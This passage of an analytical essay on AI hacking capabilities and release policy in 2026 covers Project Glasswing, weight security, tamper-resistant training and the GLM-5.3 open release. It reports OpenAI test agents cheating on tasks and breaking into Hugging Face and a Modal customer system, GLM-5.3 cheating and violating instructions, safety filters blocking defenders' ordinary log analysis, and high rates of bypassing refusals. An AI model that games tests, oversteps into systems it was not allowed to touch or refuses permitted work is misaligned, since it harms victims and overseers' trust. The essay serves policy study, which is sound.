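Hardening removes the first releaser's reason to act but leaves the second's, the company's, unchanged, and may even strengthen it. If courts made the company pay for harm done with its model, fewer successful attacks would mean smaller payments. Suppose the company's expected cost is 20 and half of that is liability of this kind. When hardening cuts successful misuse to a third, the liability falls from 10 to about 3, and the company's net gain rises from 30 to about 37.

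Some releasers fall between the two. A person who strips a model's safeguards to sell it to criminals earns less if the criminals' attacks stop working, so hardening also reduces V. A company that cares about its reputation may hold back a model because of the harm it could do, even if the law doesn't require it to. But most of these considerations concern how the releaser views the release, which a hospital can do little to change by patching its computers.

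The agents that attacked Hugging Face had nothing to gain or lose that a threat or a strong defence could change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read about a stricter marking scheme, but OpenAI was not using it, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Before they reached Hugging Face, one agent had also broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and found nothing useful there. This resembles displacement, but it did not result from a decision about risk.

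Making attacks expensive would not have discouraged the agents, because OpenAI was paying for the computing. It could have stopped them only by using up their budget. Good defences would still have helped protect Hugging Face, which did eventually detect and remove the intruder. Threats can instead influence the laboratory, which decides how much to spend on containing its tests and has money and a reputation to lose. Punishment may therefore work better than denial for known developers, provided the law imposes a duty they can be punished for breaching. Neither punishment nor denial has much influence on an anonymous leaker who wants openness for its own sake.

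### Measures aimed at the release

If strong defences elsewhere do not discourage releases, governments and developers have to act on the models themselves as well.

| Measure | Who has to act | Does it work on copies already in circulation? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Developer | No | Deliberate releases |
| Staged release | Developer | No | Ends when the weights come out |
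| Filtering training data | Developer, before training | Yes | Information that users supply |
| Tamper-resistant training | Developer | Partly | Determined modifiers |
| Hosting rules | Websites and cloud companies | Partly | File-sharing and private copies |
| Hardening victims | Every potential victim | Yes | The release still happens |

**Securing the weights.** A developer can keep few copies, encrypt them, limit who may read them and watch for large transfers. Larger models are easier to protect because they take longer to copy out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. After the July breach, OpenAI encrypted the weights of the research model mainly responsible and locked them away. Its agents had gained administrator control over one of its research clusters, so a laboratory now has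 to protect its weights from its own models as well as from spies and disloyal staff. These measures would not have prevented the LLaMA leak if, as seems likely, the files came from someone Meta had approved. Meta could have let researchers use the model on its own servers, but they would have had less freedom to study it.

In a staged release, a developer can give outside testers or approved users access first and publish the weights later. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The delay gives defenders more time, and the developer can still decide against release before it publishes the weights.

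Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences, because filtered models resist later tampering far better than models that developers patch after training. It also protects stolen copies, whereas a thief leaves behind any filter that runs outside the model. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but researchers found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that a user gives it.

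**Tamper-resistant training.** Developers also try to make refusals harder to remove. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report* describes this work as promising but so far hard to do robustly, and a little additional training can often undo current safeguards. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tests a defence that a developer can add to a finished model in minutes. On one model, it cut the success rate of a standard method of removing refusals from 85% to about 2%. Against an attacker who adapted to the defence, the success rate rose to 65% in the worst case, compared with 58% for the best of the defences that take more compute. The tests did not include attackers who train the model further. Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough effort can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make it onerous, which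 is denial in Nye's sense of using up the attacker's time and resources.

**Hosting rules.** Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub could check who uploads and downloads the riskiest models and remove the worst copies. Almost every user has to go through such sites, but the LLaMA files spread by file-sharing, where no one checks users. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. The largest models also need a lot of computing power to run, so cloud companies could check their customers, though this will not stop a wealthy group with its own machines.

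Four of the six measures depend on a developer who is willing or obliged to take them. Hardening victims does not, which makes it especially valuable when the weights are already public and nobody knows who posted them. But it requires thousands of separate organisations to act, and they may do so slowly, as the NHS did in 2017.

### Societal resilience in the November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues make resilience part of the decision to release a model. Their framework, published in November 2026 by Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, asks developers to weigh the settings in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once someone removes its safeguards, and how well society can withstand and recover from the harm. The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the last determines how much is tolerable.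 Societal resilience includes public education about misinformation, stronger computer security and the screening of DNA orders. A release becomes unacceptable when the risk exceeds what society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable the next.

Hardening a country's hospitals and power grid should deter attackers, but it also gives a developer that follows this framework more freedom to publish a more capable model. Total harm could then stay about the same even as defences improve. This is defensible if open models bring large benefits, as Tse and colleagues think they do, but there is no reason to expect better defences to slow releases.

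They also argue that open models strengthen resilience by equipping defenders. The Hugging Face breach partly supports this. Its security team first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. A commentary from ORF Middle East concludes that defenders everywhere need capable open models, because access programmes for the strongest closed ones cover a few hundred approved organisations and nobody can predict who will be attacked next. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach. But Hugging Face's staff work with such models every day, and a hospital or a water company would have found it much harder to set one up during an attack.

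Z.AI has a commercial interest in a framework that leaves room for open releases, but parts of the framework are strict. Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, to test it after modifying it as a well-funded attacker would, and to suspend release if it crosses certain limits. They say that if a model turns out to be too dangerous after publication, the only measures left are those taken by the rest of society.

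The framework is vaguer about how to measure resilience. It calls for a "holistic judgment" but gives no scale, so a developer that wants to publish must estimate how much harm other people can bear. It refers to the resilience of the society receiving the model, but people in every society can download a published model at once, including in the least prepared. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This excludes break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, even though stripped copies of equally capable models would run without a company like OpenAI checking the logs. They accept that open release lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers obtain them.

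## Project Glasswing: fixing software before the capability spreads

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing to give defenders the head start that Tse and colleagues' argument depends on. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to offer it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair important software before other developers built models with the same skills.

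Nobody could say who would eventually misuse such skills, so Anthropic could not deter them by threatening punishment. But while no other model was as good, it could control access to the skills by vetting the defenders who used its model. That control would end when somebody else built a comparable model, and sooner if somebody published one.

### The adaptation buffer

The interval before that happens is the adaptation buffer, a term from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Toner (2025) observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can therefore monitor the few companies at the frontier, but it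 would have to watch more and more people to permanently keep a particular skill from spreading.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium each year. At first the authorities would only have to track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She argues that the skill will spread anyway, so it is sensible to use the warning time to prepare.

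Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, for example by keeping new models private for some months, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous abilities so that preparation starts earlier. Project Glasswing relied mainly on delay. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may still be too short or the repairs too difficult, and that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

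An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), had made a similar case. Most work on AI safety tries to change what a model can do or who can get it, but the paper called for more attention to what society does once the capability exists. A summary, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divides these measures into avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm and remedying its consequences. With AI-written scam emails, prosecuting scammers would be avoidance, a better spam filter would be defence and a refund from the bank would be a remedy. Glasswing was almost entirely defence, and it did little for a hospital that needed to restore its records after a successful attack.

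### Who received the model, and what it found

Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.

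On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting it.

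By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The company's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the example of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic and found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Human reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094 (62%).

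### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed account of what a defender did with this access. Through 2025 it fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs a month. That rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the new model found 271 of the April bugs, which were fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, some with the same model and some with other models or older methods.

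Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's earlier figure of 22 security bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed in Firefox 148. Part of the twelvefold increase since then came from Mozilla's own improvements. Its engineers had tried older models such as GPT-4 and given up because of the false alarms. They then built a system that required the model to write a test triggering each bug, which weeded out plausible mistakes. They ran many copies at once, each searching one file, and connected the results to their normal process for removing duplicates, judging severity and shipping repairs. More than 100 people contributed code. When the stronger model became available, they only had to add it to the existing system.

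Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Even with a high-rated bug, an attacker normally has to combine several flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few powers. Mozilla doesn't check whether each bug is exploitable in practice, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more.

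In earlier years, researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with the shared templates from which the browser builds its objects. Mozilla responded by freezing the templates, which closed the whole route instead of one hole at a time. The logs show that the model tried this route repeatedly and failed. A design decision Mozilla made before the model existed had denied this route to a very capable attacker.

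Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He may be right about Firefox, but Mozilla owns its code, pays its engineers and can update its users' browsers automatically. Few organisations have all three advantages.

### Better at exploiting flaws, perhaps not at finding them

Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, which the research group Epoch AI checked separately in June 2026. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests into an index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

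The evidence about finding flaws was weaker, because no good test of that skill existed. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching at the time, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than the earlier tools.

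If public models could already find most flaws, then so could attackers, and the restriction could protect little of the defenders' head start in finding them. Anthropic mainly held back the ability to build attacks. Attackers need this ability more than defenders do, although Epoch AI notes that defenders also benefit from it because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Organisations outside the programme could have started work with public models, as Mozilla did in February.

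Whether other models can find the same flaws as Mythos Preview also affects how useful the repairs were. Fixing a flaw that no attacker would ever have discovered protects nobody. But if several models can find a flaw, the next open-weight model probably will too, so fixing it is more likely to be useful.

### Finding outran fixing

Outside companies like Mozilla, repairs came slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. The company gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some fixes. Maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious bug took two weeks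 to patch on average.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Anthropic's public record of these flaws since then. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes the record as of early September, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) updates it to 9 November. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a later count from Anthropic that looks considerably better.

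| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counts | Number | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 8 September | Garrity | All findings | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 9 November | VulnCheck | All findings | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| 30 November | EconoTimes | Flaws identified in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

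The shares are not comparable. VulnCheck divides by every finding, including thousands that no maintainer has received, and its figures include 1,654 duplicates and 419 reports that Anthropic withdrew. The record evidently leaves out much of what partners did with their own code, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one release than VulnCheck counts for the entire project. VulnCheck also sells information about software flaws, so it has a stake in how people judge a rival source. Still, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November, and the record shows only 15 more fixes. Even on Anthropic's figures, seven out of eight of the flaws it had identified in open-source projects had no confirmed fix.

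Money explains part of the difference between Mozilla and the rest. Companies using Claude Security, which scans a customer's code, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks with an ordinary public model. A volunteer who maintains a free library has even less incentive to pay for repairs than the hospitals that WannaCry hit. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of computing, which is most useful for finding flaws, and gave $4 million to groups that support the people who must fix them.

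In June the company said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and many partners were already using the model to write patches. According to EconoTimes, it also plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline may get maintainers with staff to work faster, but if a maintainer is an overloaded volunteer, attackers could read about the flaw before a fix exists.

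A long list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous if stolen, as the Shadow Brokers leak of an intelligence agency's list showed. Anthropic now holds details of thousands of such flaws. At the launch, it published only cryptographic hashes of many of them, short codes that will later prove it knew the details without revealing them now. The details still have to be stored somewhere, and they could be stolen from there.

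Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. This could mean that the fixes arrived in time, or that attackers would have ignored most of these flaws anyway.

### How long the buffer lasts

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months,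 down from six to ten for most of 2025.

AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they have no defenders. CAISI (2026), AISI's US government counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* put Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The methods differ, so the higher number doesn't show that the gap had widened.

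These lags are averages over ordinary progress, and AISI warns that they do not predict how soon open models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. A model ahead of the trend may take longer to match, but attackers do not need a complete match. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

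How much protection four or seven months can buy depends on how quickly the owners of vulnerable machines install fixes. Suppose they repair half of the remaining machines in every period of *h* months. After *t* months the share still exposed is

**2^(−t/h)**

If the number of exposed machines halves every month (h = 1), about 6% are still exposed after four months and under 1% after seven. If halving takes three months, the figures are about 40% and 20%. In some rows of the table, owners start late because maintainers need two months to check the flaw and write a fix. In another row, 9% of machines never receive the fix, which is close to the share of open flaws that Abbasi expected to stay open indefinitely.

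| How quickly owners install fixes | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remainder every month | 6% | 0.8% |
| Half every month, starting two months late | 25% | 3% |
| Half every month, except 9% that never do | 15% | 10% |
| Half every three months | 40% | 20% |
| Half every three months, starting two months late | 63% | 31% |

Within the measured range, installation speed matters more than the length of the buffer. A defender who has four months and halves the share of systems still unpatched every month ends up with a smaller share than one who has seven months and takes three months to halve it. To get below 1%, owners would have to halve the share every 18 days with a four-month buffer, or every 32 days with a seven-month buffer. Delay at the start also uses up the buffer, and Glasswing's open-source work got stuck at that stage.

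If 100 million machines run a program and 0.8% of them remain unpatched, that is 800,000 machines, nearly four times as many as WannaCry infected. The unpatched machines are not a random sample, and probably include many factory controllers and, as in the NHS in 2017, MRI scanners.

### A published fix also helps attackers

The arithmetic treats a fix as pure gain, but releasing one also tells attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed. This used to take an expert days or weeks. On 8 June Anthropic published a test of how far AI had shortened it, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some machines still have.)

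Xiao and colleagues gave each model the code changes from 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, along with versions of the program from before and after each fix. The models had no internet access, and Anthropic had turned off their safeguards. Mythos Preview produced an input that triggered the flaw in 14 cases, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then built eight working attacks in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The best public model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two.

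Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so a fix is visible before the update that contains it is released. For the fixes in the test, the median gap was 19 days, during which no user could have installed the fix. The first attack was ready 18 days before the updated browser was released. Installation takes more time, so the full patch gap is longer than 19 days, even for a browser that updates itself and whose maker is unusually quick to release fixes.

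Attackers have less to work with on Windows because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes from January and February 2026 as compiled programs, and it still built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. None of the public models built one. Microsoft had judged 14 of the 21 flaws unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them. A hospital that installs only the fixes Microsoft marks as urgent would have left those flaws unpatched.

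The tests leave out several steps of a real attack. The Firefox attacks worked on the JavaScript engine alone and would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox, and the Windows attacks assumed that the intruder could already run programs on the computer. An attacker also has to find victims and avoid detection. But expert labour was the scarcest input, and removing the need for it lowers C in the attacker's inequality for anyone who can pay a few thousand dollars.

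The buffer of months applies to flaws that nobody has disclosed. Once a fix is visible, a capable model needs only hours to work out an attack from it. Glasswing sped up the release of fixes, and each one left everyone who had not installed it with only that shorter time to do so. The risk is still worth taking, since an unfixed flaw stays open to whoever finds it next, but a surge of fixes is dangerous for organisations that cannot install them quickly enough.

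Mozilla has responded by releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Xiao and colleagues think a more durable answer is to have fewer flaws to patch, by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors and by adding protections that defeat a whole class of attack. Firefox's frozen templates are one such protection. These measures don't depend on releasing each fix before attackers exploit the flaw, though rewriting old software takes years.

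### Who was left out

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, a Stimson Center commentary published at the end of June 2026, objects to selective access partly because it concentrates power over AI in a few companies and government agencies. Anthropic chose who could defend themselves with the best tool, and the US government then showed how much control it had over access. On 9 June Anthropic released a public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, which passed risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later Amazon told officials about a way round the safeguards, and the government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut off their access at any time, and the commentary expects some of them to turn to Chinese models instead.

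The Stimson Center also argues that restricting access draws money and attention away from making systems resilient. It points out that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal civilian cyber security agency's budget while tightening control of the models. The proposed cut is a good reason to doubt the government's priorities, but it doesn't show that restricting the model caused the neglect of resilience. Anthropic began its repair programme on the same day as its restriction, which was meant to allow time for the repairs.

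Selected access also helps outsiders. When Mozilla or Microsoft repairs a flaw, everyone who uses the product benefits, including people in countries with no Glasswing partner, so the programme gives priority to shared software. The programme does nothing for code that an organisation wrote for itself, a badly configured network or a clinic that never installs the update. In June, when about 200 had such tools, Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need them. By October it had replaced the single programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

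Others thought the restriction was becoming pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap with Mythos. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls attempts to stop the spread of AI brittle because they depend on a single choke point, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. These objections apply less to a delay of a few months than to long-term restriction, and the Stimson Center itself concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Toner similarly wants a short delay and a great effort to use it. The remaining disagreement is about that effort, and on this point the repair figures support the critics.

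### Replacing cryptography before anyone attacks it

Software flaws have known attackers, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked the world to strengthen cryptography against an attacker who may not exist. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

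The remedy, post-quantum cryptography, already existed. Much of the internet's encryption relies on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that today's computers cannot solve in any useful time but that a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, and governments and companies had been gradually adopting it in case someone builds such a machine. The two laboratories said that the new weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, and each brought forward its own switch to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a joint statement on the transition dated 2 December. On the same day, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their transition, according to The Record.

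Deterrence has almost no part in this, because there is no suspect to threaten. Someone who can read encrypted messages has every reason to keep quiet about it, so victims might never learn that there is an attacker to identify. Switching algorithms works the same way against a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or a rogue AI system. Secrecy about the weaknesses makes the task larger, because an organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are weak cannot replace only those.

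No one knows how long this buffer will last. Two laboratories have separately reached similar results, which suggests that a third could soon follow. The replacement algorithms also need continued testing. Anthropic's red team has reported an attack, found with Claude, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The laboratories are not moving to HAWK, but the attack is a reason to build systems in which one algorithm can quickly replace another.

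Switching to new encryption also does not protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already stored. The eavesdropper can decrypt it whenever a method becomes available, so medical records or diplomatic messages copied before the switch stay at risk for as long as their contents matter.

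## The open release of GLM-5.3 and the software emergencies of October 2026

The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders could last only until somebody published a comparable model. In late August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI came close when it published the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.AI released the model under its own name, but nobody can trace the people who run the weights, because a downloaded copy sends nothing back to its maker. In October a series of serious flaws in widely used software sent governments, banks and airlines rushing to protect themselves, and people began to call the month "Black October".

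These events are the closest thing so far to a full-scale test of relying on defence once anyone can have a capable model. The test is imperfect because closed models with similar or greater hacking skill were also in use throughout.

### A release with two weeks' notice

On 14 August Z.AI said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners could meanwhile work with the model in controlled environments. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies, should have advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported.

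Two weeks is a short time for software repair. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every month, about 70% are still exposed after two weeks. The delay gave Z.AI time to improve its safeguards, which users can remove, but left everyone else little time to improve their defences.

Z.AI published the model's scores on two tests. CyberGym gives a model the source code of a program with a known flaw, and the model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. ExploitBench starts later in the process. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixes the flaw, and builds the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws and awards up to 16 marks for each, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running the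 attacker's own code.

| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | – | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% |

These are Z.AI's own measurements, as reported in the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The lead on CyberGym is under one percentage point, and the test does not measure how well a model finds unknown flaws. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 crashes, and manual checks confirmed only nine of them as new flaws.

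ExploitBench is more informative because it resembles what an attacker does with a published fix. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models of August by more than 20 points, but attackers did not need a model that good. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. GLM-5.3's score came from Z.AI, whose score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's, so GLM-5.3 was probably a little behind Mythos Preview. Z.AI reached that level in under five months, while Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 12.

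Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training the existing GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks, including security tasks, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the size of that jump as unintended. Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, so anyone with enough computing power and skill could have tried something similar. A test of a model on the day of its release may therefore underestimate what people can later make from it.

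### Safeguards and outside tests

Baptista and Chen list several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and training the model to refuse malicious ones. The screening stays on Z.AI's servers when somebody downloads the weights. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

GLM-5.3's refusals were also weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has defended restricted access. But CAISI had found a similar weakness in the previous model, GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an attack when the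 request looked like ordinary technical work. In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Earlier tests had been more reassuring. In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, on ExploitBench. It failed to run an attacker's code on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20. GLM-5.3, which came later, built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026).

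*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw the model complete multistage attacks in some evaluations and violate its instructions in others. An anonymous user who runs such a model may therefore cause damage that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

### Epoch AI's Firefox test

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the most detailed public demonstration, which came at the end of October. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The researchers gave the model only what was public when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that users had not yet received. The model then built a web page that could read a file from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, with no click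 or download.

The method worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the quickest took 12 hours. Anthropic's June test had covered only the JavaScript engine, whereas these attacks also had to get past the rest of Firefox's protections. Those protections slowed GLM-5.3, and on the most recent versions the model needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

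The low price does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic test environment. A criminal group would face some of the same costs, though one group could do the work once and sell the result. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Chrome and never broke in. They warn that an attack might succeed with better instructions or a stronger model, but the difference between the browsers suggests that the target's defences still mattered.

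Neither Z.AI nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work. Ament and colleagues had described it as a security exercise, and say that their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They advise shrinking the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but an attack that takes two days to build can still work for most of that week.

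### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 security researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws, which they nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of that week, reports that two teams had found both flaws using closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The teams were Calif, a Californian company working within an OpenAI programme, and Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google.

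A 2024 audit had already found one of the flaws, but nobody could work out how to turn it into an attack and PHP's developers could not agree on a fix, so they left it alone. Silcock thinks AI models are particularly good at building a complete attack from a vague description of a weakness. Other software projects presumably also have records of flaws that people once judged harmless.

| October 2026 | Event |
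|---|---|
| 17th | First attempts to exploit the PHP flaws |
| 20th | An online post reveals that the flaws exist; PHP promises fixes for the next day |
| 21st | PHP releases the fixes |
| 22nd | Cloudflare has counted millions of attempts |
| 26th | Reports of successful attacks on decoy servers |
| 28th | Reports of break-ins by hackers linked to China |
| 30th | Report of an attack on Alpine Linux through a separate flaw in GitLab |

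The people who knew about the flaws had agreed to keep them secret until 22 October so that the fixes and details would appear together. On 20 October someone posted the flaws' identifiers, a severity score and the planned date on the forum Hacker News. *PHP2Shell* (2026), an article on the unrelated news site The Hacker News, notes that the post did not explain how the flaws worked. PHP brought its release forward by a day. The PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for leaking a video of the attack and the company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early.

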